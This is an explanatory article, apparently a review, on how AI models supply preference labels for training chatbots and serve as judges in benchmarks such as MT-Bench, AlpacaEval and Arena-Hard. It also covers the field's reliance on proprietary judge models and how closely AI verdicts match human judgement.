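# AI-Generated Preference Labels and the Search for Independent Evaluation of Language Models

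## What are preference labels, and how did AI models come to supply them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then fine-tune it on examples of requests with good answers, and after that they usually train it on pairs of answers to the same request. Each pair has a preference label, which records which answer is better. Until about 2022, paid crowdworkers supplied most of these labels. Since then, developers have used other language models for much of the labeling, a practice known as AI feedback. Researchers now often use language models to evaluate finished chatbots as well. A model in either role is usually called a judge.

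Many AI judges are proprietary, so one company holds the model's weights and can change or withdraw the model. A chatbot's training and its published score can therefore both depend on the same company's product.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with their handwriting. The model produces two answers, one setting out a short daily exercise and the other recommending a better pen. An annotator reads both and picks the exercise. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for training models on such choices, write the result as a row with four entries: the prompt, the two answers, and a single bit indicating the better answer. The row doesn't record why the annotator preferred that answer or by how much. A training set has tens or hundreds of thousands of such rows.

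One way to use them is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two of these numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices in the data. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the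 labels come from humans, and RLAIF when they come from AI. Either way, the reward model applies what it learned from a limited set of labels to any number of new answers, including the annotators' quirks as well as their good judgment.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model. The method, DPO for short, reads the score off the chatbot's own probabilities. For each labelled pair it raises the value of

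log σ( β·log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β·log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant, often 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the expression inside σ is zero and the predicted chance of the label is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the exercise answer and halves that of the pen answer, that chance rises to about 53%. The model in training never has to write new answers, so a fixed file of labels is enough, which made preference training practical for small groups.

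To grade the trained chatbot, researchers have it and a reference model answer the same new prompts. A judge picks the better answer to each prompt, and the chatbot's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In AlpacaFarm, reinforcement learning with a reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's win rate against OpenAI's Davinci003 from 44% to 55%. Ties commonly count as half a win. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a small experiment that used a judge's labels directly for DPO training, reports 18 wins, 2 losses and 4 ties, a win rate of 0.83. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 0.94.

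### From crowdworkers to GPT-4

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had trained its early assistants on crowdworkers' judgments of which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmless. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. The researchers showed the model a conversation, two candidate replies marked (A) and (B), and one of sixteen written principles, such as a request to choose the less harmful reply. They used the probabilities the model gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the labels, so a 70/30 split was recorded as 70/30. These soft labels trained a better model than forced yes-or-no verdicts did. The final data had 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The later steps, training a reward model and then reinforcement learning,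 stayed the same.

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method in statistical terms: it replaces the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does. How well this works depends on how closely the AI's probability tracks the person's.

The obvious attraction of AI labels was their low price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a label for a summarization task cost $0.06 from an AI and $0.67 from a human, even though the AI labelled every pair twice, once in each order. The ratio is rough because the estimate leaves out the training of human annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller. Simulated labels cost Dubois and colleagues $6 per thousand, about a fiftieth of what they paid people for the same number.

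Speed was another reason to use AI labels. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models, gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month in 2023, and a developer may want to compare dozens of versions of a model in that time. Bai and colleagues also wanted to change what they were training for without collecting new human labels.

Consistency is harder to quantify, but AlpacaFarm gives some idea of it. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt were too uniform to imitate a group of human annotators, so Dubois and colleagues had to build thirteen different simulated annotators and flip a quarter of the training labels at random. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". AI labels tend to be the reverse. Their lower noise is useful, but their shared bias does not average out over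 many labels as random errors partly do.

For Constitutional AI, Anthropic had used its own models as labellers. In October 2023, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public dataset of GPT-4's judgements, which made one company's model the labeller for many other people's chatbots. The team, centred on Tsinghua University, collected 63,967 prompts and drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. They gave GPT-4 all four answers at once, with a written guide to what each score meant. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a rationale for every score. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so some of the answers it scored were its own.

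UltraFeedback contains 340,025 comparison pairs. The largest human-labelled set in Cui and colleagues' survey, Anthropic's helpfulness data, had 118,263. Human labels for every UltraFeedback pair would cost roughly $228,000 at the $0.67 rate, while labels at $0.06 would cost about $20,000.

### How a judge grades a finished model

Grading changed in the same way at almost the same time. Older benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or short answers that a program can check, but scores on these are weak evidence of whether a model can write a good travel article or give good advice. Three benchmarks that use a language model as the grader became standard.

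Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. One asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In the usual version of MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades each answer without comparing it with another model's. It is instructed to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It writes a short explanation, then gives a mark from 1 to 10. A model's score is the mean of its 160 marks.

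AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm and uses its 805 instructions, which come from five existing test sets. It compares a model's answer to each instruction with a baseline model's answer. A judge model returns the probability that the new model's answer is better, and the average over all 805 instructions is the win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50% by construction. The baseline was at first Davinci003, but by 2024 GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

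Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the length of an answer affected the judge's verdict. When they told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate dropped to 22.9%; when they told it to give as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the verdict for answers of equal length, which narrowed the range of win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

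Li, Chiang and colleagues introduced Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). In its default set-up, OpenAI's models select the prompts, supply the baseline answers and decide the winner. The researchers started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each for seven qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500 demanding ones. The baseline answers come from an older GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two candidates with it and chooses one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one side to "significantly better" for the other. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed, because judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate.

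| Benchmark | Prompts | Compared with | Default judge | Score | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, two turns each | Nothing | GPT-4 | Mean mark, 1–10 | $10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, now adjusted for length | $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate from a five-point verdict | $20 |

The costs are Li and colleagues' estimates from 2024. The designs have stayed in use longer than the models in the table. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a paper on training with unreliable labels, still graded answers to AlpacaEval prompts with the single-answer instruction that Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023.

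### One judge in both roles

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a small chatbot that a team at Hugging Face trained on preference labels derived from GPT-4's scores. The team first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four answers to each prompt. The answer with the highest average score became the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. The team used DPO to train the model on these pairs, without any human labelling, and training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

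Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of Llama 2 Chat's 6.86, although Llama 2 Chat was ten times its size and Meta had trained it on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr scored slightly lower than Llama 2 Chat, with 90.6% to 92.7%. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, and Zephyr had been trained on GPT-4's preferences. Tunstall and colleagues list this as the study's main limitation and describe GPT-4 as "known to be biased towards models distilled from it".

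They also ran tests that don't need a judge. Zephyr led the 7-billion-parameter models in their comparison on four multiple-choice benchmarks, scoring 61.4 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, against 55.4 for Mistral's chat version. That is decent evidence that the training had not damaged the model. It doesn't settle whether Zephyr was better at conversation than Llama 2 Chat, since multiple-choice tests don't measure that.

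Labelling and grading are nearly the same task for a judge, which takes an instruction and some answers and returns a verdict. Mistakes have different consequences in the two roles, though. If a grading judge overrates long answers, the published score is wrong, but anyone who kept the answers can grade them again with another judge. If a labelling judge has the same bias, the student model learns to write long answers, and regrading won't undo that. When one judge does both jobs, the student learns the judge's preferences and then scores higher for matching them. Researchers call this gain preference leakage, and no one can tell it from a real improvement by the score alone.

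### Who supplies the labels now

Companies often keep their preference data private, so the clearest view of current practice comes from groups that publish everything, mainly the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Its Tülu 3 recipe used a single labeller, OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the successor to that recipe, for which the team tried to modernize the UltraFeedback method with GPT-4.1 as the new judge. The team found that the data worked well only after they deliberately widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers.

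The resulting DPO set for Olmo 3's chat model has 260,000 pairs, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down:

- 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models.
- 125,000 pairs with no judge at all. The chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected one from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B. The label rests on the assumption that the larger model writes the better answer.
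- 10,000 pairs from longer conversations, whose final answers come from a stronger and a weaker model in the same way.

The source of the labels affects how the trained model behaves. In the same paper's experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement with users than training on the Qwen pairs alone.

A judge's preferences can also carry over to subjects that its labels barely cover. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examined brand recommendations, a topic almost absent from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 preference data. Where GPT-4o and Tülu's base model favoured different brands, DPO moved Tülu's choice towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 90% interval runs from 2 to 14 points and the test used a later release of GPT-4o than the one that labelled the data.

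Newer work mostly keeps the AI labeller and changes other parts of the process. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tries to select the most informative pairs and has a large language model label them. Other researchers use an AI judge's scores directly as the reward, without storing preference labels. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B scored every answer against a rubric. That judge is also from OpenAI, but its weights are open, so others can download it and rerun it unchanged. The 30,823 prompts came from two collections of human choices, Anthropic's early preference data and Chatbot Arena, but this stage of training used only the prompts, not the choices.

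## How much does the field depend on a few companies' models as judges?

OpenAI's models supplied the labels or verdicts in much of the work described so far, but a few well-known benchmarks may not be typical of the field. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) looked more broadly at research on natural language generation (NLG), the study of systems that write text. It collected 14,171 papers from four conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of those it analysed, under 1% used an AI judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, and only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an AI judge against people.

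### What the counts cover

According to an earlier version of the study, *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), three open-weight models read the full text of each paper and answered yes or no to whether it dealt with text generation and whether it used automatic metrics, AI judges or human evaluators. A fourth model then checked the majority answer. To test this method, eleven researchers annotated 110 of the papers. The final answers matched theirs 95% of the time on AI judges and 90% on human evaluation, but only 77% on whether a paper was about text generation. Two human readers agreed on that question only 82% of the time, so the unclear category accounts for much of the disagreement.

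The percentages come from a subset of 3,334 of the 14,171 papers. The models classed 8,019 papers as text generation. The team then removed fifteen tasks, including code generation, mathematical reasoning and instruction following (which AlpacaEval measures), and kept the papers on the thirty most common remaining tasks. The models found an AI judge in 14% of the whole collection, or about 1,980 papers, but only 679 of those are in the subset. The 46% therefore applies to dialogue, summarization, question answering and similar work, and leaves out about two thirds of the papers that used a judge.

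The 16% is a share of all the analysed papers from 2025, including those that used no AI judge. Among papers that used one, about a third compared it with human evaluators. Over all six years, 433 of the 679 papers with a judge also had human evaluators, and 254 compared the two.

*Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026) found less change than the meta-analysis did. It searched 24,291 papers for telltale phrases and found human evaluation in 34% to 42% of each year's papers since 2018, with no significant trend over the past decade. Among papers from 2025, it found AI judges in only 224 and human evaluation in more than 650. The search patterns were deliberately strict, so 224 is a lower bound, and the meta-analysis is probably closer to the truth on AI judges. The fall in human evaluation is less certain. The search's recent data leave out workshops, where human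 evaluation is rarer, which could hide a small decline, but the meta-analysis's eight-point drop could also come from its choice of conferences and tasks.

Neither count ranks the judges by how often researchers used them. The meta-analysis lists 783 judge names, but this overstates the variety of judges because each version of a model has a separate name. It also reports that most of the 47 dialogue papers that used AI judges for safety criteria chose GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Schmidtová and colleagues found that roughly half of the 2025 papers with an AI judge and no human evaluation used OpenAI models available only through the company's paid interface.

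Better data are available for medicine, where studies depend mostly on one company, OpenAI. Of 130 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), 104 used at least one proprietary judge and 71 used only proprietary judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 studies used GPT models as judges, and 27 of those used no other model family. Six studies used Claude and four used Gemini.

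### What the owner controls

The company that owns a proprietary judge model decides which version answers a request, what to charge, how long the model stays available and what customers may do with the output.

Researchers usually try to keep the same model version by requesting a dated release, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, because the plain name may later point to a different model. This doesn't always work when another company hosts the model. In February 2024, Microsoft's *Model retirements* announced an "in-place upgrade" from one GPT-4 Turbo preview to the next. When OpenAI shut down several GPT-4 versions in March 2026, the automation service Make sent its customers' requests to GPT-4.1, and its *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* warned that menus might still display the old name. Someone running a judge through such a service could receive verdicts from a different model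 without seeing an error.

A model's retirement is harder to work around. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, which shut down on 11 December 2026. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that they would shut down on 14 January 2027. Users who reach a model through an institution can have even less time. On 19 March 2026, the IT Center of RWTH Aachen, a German university, told its users that they would lose GPT-4o on 31 March. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, became the default.

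*Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026) tested how thirteen judge models fail when a supplied reference answer conflicts with what they learned in training. Three were proprietary, and the researchers properly recorded their versions, which were dated releases of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Even so, OpenAI's schedule removes all three within about a year of the paper's publication. The other ten are Llama and Qwen models, which anyone with a copy can still run.

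Price has mattered less so far. Grading costs $10 to $20 per model by 2024 estimates, which is a small part of most research budgets. But the company that owns the judge can change the price, and having to replace the judge may cost more.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use matter more for training than for grading, because both companies restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. A preference label is an output, so a developer who trains a rival chatbot on GPT-4.1's labels may be breaking OpenAI's terms. A researcher who only publishes a win rate runs much less risk of breaking them.

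### The judges behind AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval uses the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, according to its *Leaderboard*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the model's shutdown date as 26 March 2026, and a reply under *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum confirms that the company no longer offers it.

AlpacaEval's maintainers had tried to keep the judge fixed, and one of their release notes lists a return to the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo as a bug fix. The documentation for tatsu-lab's *alpaca-eval*, the software that runs the benchmark, still gives the GPT-4 Turbo judge as the default, so a newcomer who follows it will request a model that OpenAI no longer offers. OpenAI suggested GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 as replacements, but both are scheduled to shut down by mid-January 2027.

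The existing leaderboard remains available because the baseline's answers and the old verdicts are saved as text, but nobody can add a new model to it under the same conditions.

Arena-Hard lost its original judge, also a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, on the same day, along with the GPT-4 version that wrote its baseline answers. Its maintainers had already released a second version in 2025 with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, but GPT-4.1 is now scheduled for retirement.

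### When the judge changes and the answers stay the same

A newer judge might simply be better, and replacing the old one would then be an improvement despite some inconvenience. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using four datasets that already had reference judgements. They kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, moving up through four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax.

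Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size was the only step that gave a statistically robust gain, and it did so on only two datasets. On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Accuracy on paired answers changed by no more than about two percentage points between consecutive MiniMax releases, and none of those changes was significant. The newest MiniMax model still reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The best judge also varied by dataset, so there is no single "strongest available judge" to use as a replacement.

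Accuracy can stay level while individual scores move a good deal. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked at the scores themselves. They used 348 machine-learning research proposals, many with flaws that human reviewers had identified, and had older and newer versions of three open-weight judges score the same texts. They expressed each change in standard deviations (SD) of the scores:

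| Replacement | Mean score | Gap between sound and flawed proposals, old → new | Share of top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 SD | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, not significant | 1.00 → 3.92 SD | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 SD | 59% |

Some of the turnover in the last column is noise, because the same judge gives somewhat different scores when run twice. Changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

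Two of the newer judges were better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, but the newer Mistral was much worse. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote comments specific to each one. Rewording the prompt partly fixed this, and the same model didn't have the problem on a set of code reviews, so a judge that works on one task may fail on another.

The obvious remedy is a conversion formula, like the one between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Zhang and Yang tried

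new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

with γ and δ estimated from the data. Even when they fitted it to the full pool of proposals, it accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores had moved, for both Qwen and Gemma. Gemma shows why. Compared with the old version, the new one was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals, as human reviewers had rated them, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. Adding a constant to every score would make one of those differences larger. More generally, a formula that always turns a higher old score into a higher new one leaves the old ranking intact, so it can't reproduce the cases where two proposals changed places.

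Proprietary judges also change between versions. GPT-5.5 scored the proposals 0.73 SD more strictly than GPT-5.4, and a third of the proposals switched between acceptance and rejection. A correction fitted to a small reference set reduced that share to 19%, which is useful but still far from restoring the old scale.

Three replacements are too few to show how a typical one behaves, and results from research proposals may not apply to chatbot answers. But the problem also occurs in other set-ups. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which changes the reviewing model while keeping the scientific papers and prompt fixed, cites a study by Han and Kim in which a judge from another provider changed the ranking of the systems under test. Its own results suggest one possible cause, which is that a newer judge may have seen more of the test material during training. Recent Claude models could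 recall papers from their titles alone, and one version accepted every already-decided paper that it flagged as recognized.

### Testing a replacement before using it

Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 calls on a frozen reference set, meaning items that stay the same from one judge to the next. Theirs had 48 proposals: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary ones. The researcher scores them with both judges and then makes these checks in order:

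1. Has the new judge stopped discriminating? If more than half of its scores fall on one value, or the gap between sound and flawed items is below 0.30 SD, don't use it.
2. Has the ranking changed? If the two judges' rankings agree less than either judge agrees with itself on a second run, score everything again with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Has only the general level moved? If more than 10% of items cross the pass mark, fit a correction on the reference set.

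The thresholds are provisional, because Zhang and Yang set them after seeing part of their data. With the thresholds fixed, they tried the test on the GPT pair and a pair from DeepSeek. The test indicated a correction for both. Rescoring the larger pool confirmed the GPT diagnosis, but they did not rescore the pool for DeepSeek.

The trial costs little, but it has to be run while the old judge is still available. A researcher who waits until after the shutdown has only the saved scores, and can't measure how consistent the old judge was unless it had scored the same items twice. Keeping the old judge, one of the two options in the second check, is usually impossible with a proprietary model, though OpenAI says its sales team can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

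### What dependence costs, and why researchers accept it

When a judge model is retired, researchers have to either grade all the earlier models again or stop comparing new results with old ones. Regrading a hundred models would cost $1,000 to $2,000 at the 2024 estimates, which many groups can afford. It also requires the original answers, which nobody can generate again if the chatbots that wrote them have been retired too. In October 2026 someone on OpenAI's developer forum asked for archived outputs and benchmark data from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the request had no replies a month later.

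Researchers have good reasons to use proprietary judges anyway. AlpacaEval's documentation recommends GPT-4 Turbo because it agreed well with the project's human annotations, could read long inputs and was "pretty cheap". Schmidtová and colleagues note that OpenAI's models have so far agreed with human judgement better than open-weight ones. Small groups can use proprietary judges without owning graphics processors, and results from different laboratories are easier to compare when everyone uses the same judge.

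Open weights do not guarantee a good judge either. The worst failure in Zhang and Yang's study came from an open-weight model, Mistral Small 3.2, although its users could go back to version 3.1.

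## How closely do AI judges match human judgement?

The case for AI judges rests largely on a result that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-4 agreed with people about which chatbot answer was better in 85% of comparisons, while people agreed with each other in 81%. Fifty-eight annotators, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing six chatbots' answers to the MT-Bench questions. Agreement here means the chance that two different judges, such as GPT-4 and a randomly chosen annotator, give the same verdict on a random question.

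Both figures leave out ties, which removed about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. The researchers also calculated agreement with ties kept as a third possible verdict, counting GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. GPT-4 then agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. On the follow-up questions the figures were 66% and 67%, so neither rate is clearly higher.

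GPT-4 could therefore stand in for one annotator about as well as another annotator could, on questions where annotators often disagreed. The researchers also showed annotators GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own. Annotators called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement also depends on how lopsided the comparisons are. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 80 of 100 prompts, and a judge gives these verdicts (the numbers are invented):

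| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| People prefer B | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 82 prompts, but a judge that always picked A would agree on 80. On the 20 prompts where people preferred B, this judge agreed with them on only 6.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

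Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the people chose independently, each at their usual rates. In the example, both would pick A on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of prompts and both would pick B on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so p_e is 0.74 and κ is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.31. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is one third, Zheng and colleagues' first-turn figures with ties convert to a κ of roughly 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.45 between one person and another.

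Kappa can mislead too, when nearly every item has the same label. In Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, two annotators checked whether the answers in 200 pairs were equivalent. They agreed on 184 pairs and judged 183 of those equivalent. If their 16 disagreements split evenly, kappa would be only about 0.07 despite 92% agreement. The researchers reported other coefficients for this reason. Kappa is best read alongside the raw agreement and the mix of labels.

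### Twenty tasks and twenty-one judges

MT-Bench covers one kind of judgement. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already annotated. They tested 11 models, giving them the human annotators' instructions where possible. They measured agreement with people using κ for categorical judgements and Spearman's rank correlation for graded ones. Spearman's correlation is 1 when the model puts the items in the same order as people do.

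GPT-4o did best overall, with an average κ of 0.28 and an average correlation of 0.50. The open-weight Llama 3.1 70B was close behind, at 0.28 and 0.43. The averages hide very large differences between tasks:

| Task (dataset) | Measure | GPT-4o | One person against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | κ | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
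| Chinese–English translation (WMT 2020) | Correlation | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Dialogue responses (Topical Chat, categories) | κ | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | κ | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Some models refused to judge sensitive material, and the researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random one. That explains some of the low safety scores. But random verdicts would only pull κ towards zero, so they don't explain GPT-4o's negative κ on DICES, where its verdicts tended to go against the human ones.

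All 11 models agreed more closely with non-expert annotators than with experts on graded tasks. The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is a problem for using them to grade chatbots. Both comparisons are across different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap.

The models in JUDGE-BENCH date from 2024 or earlier. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected about 541,000 verdicts on three sets of answer pairs, counting repeated runs and runs with the answer order swapped. To make the results comparable, they switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so some judges might do better in normal use.

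| Test set | Pairs | What the key records | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Which answer experts preferred | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer was chosen over a rejected one | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is correct | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |

Chance can't account for all of the big gap between agreement and κ on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. At their chance rate of one third, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Ties probably explain the difference, because the agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie and κ seems to include them. A κ of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement with ties counted. This fits the results of *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which counted ties and found that five models from 2024 and 2025 agreed with MT-Bench's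 human labels 58% to 66% of the time under a plain prompt.

The 2026 judges match human votes on MT-Bench about as well as GPT-4 did in 2023, even though models became much better in those three years. This is probably because the votes conflict with each other, and no judge can agree with both sides of a split. The improvement does show on JudgeBench, where OpenAI's main models went from a κ of 0.31 (GPT-4o) to 0.49 (GPT-4.1) to 0.61 (GPT-5.4). On MT-Bench, the same models stayed between 0.45 and 0.46.

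The ranking of the judges also depends on the test set. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between test sets, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro finished in the top three on all three. Some of these moves mean little, since the top ten on MT-Bench are within 0.07 of each other. Llama's drop is real, though, because its κ on JudgeBench was 0.28, against 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

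### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

A judge can be wrong about many single answers and still put two chatbots in the right order. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, and the judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, with random mistakes. A's expected win rate is then

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

Over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the judge would put A ahead about 99% of the time. But it would be a poor choice for deciding whether a particular answer is acceptable, or for labelling single pairs for training.

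This only works if the mistakes are unrelated to which model wrote the answer. If B uses more bullet points and the judge tends to pick answers with them, five verdicts in every hundred could easily move from A to B, even when the judge's agreement rate with humans is high. A's win rate would then fall to 49%, and adding prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

AI judges also match human judgement better when the models they compare differ more in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people, excluding ties, rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart. Developers usually want to make the harder comparison, between a model and a slightly different version of itself.

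### Position bias

Apart from self-preference, the most studied judge biases are position, length and style. Position bias is the easiest to isolate. Researchers show the judge the same two answers in both orders and record how often the winner changes. This flip rate includes some random variation, so researchers also measure how often the judge picks the answer in each position. Across both orders, an unbiased judge should pick each position half the time, so position bias is measured as the difference from 50%.

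In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had AI judges compare pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers, then swapped the order of the answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs. The first version of Claude did so for 24% and favoured whichever answer came first for 75%.

The best judges are now much more consistent. In Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reversed their verdicts on about 4% of pairs, compared with an average of 10% across 17 judges. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, the average rose to 17% and GPT-4o-mini reached 38%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reversed theirs on only 2%.

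Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge, choosing the answer in the same position 69% of the time. It was also the most repeatable, giving almost identical verdicts when the researchers ran the same comparisons again. Rerunning a judge is a common reliability check, but it would not detect this bias.

Soumik's test found less position bias. Five judges compared two identical answers, and none had a bias above 0.04. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a bias of 0.125 in Norman and colleagues' study. A judge can easily recognize identical answers and call a tie, so this test probably misses the bias that appears when two different answers are close in quality.

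The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. On MT-Bench, this raised agreement with people for all five of Soumik's judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 points, though only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was significant. On LLMBar, where every pair has a better answer, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11 points because a tie is always wrong.

### Length bias

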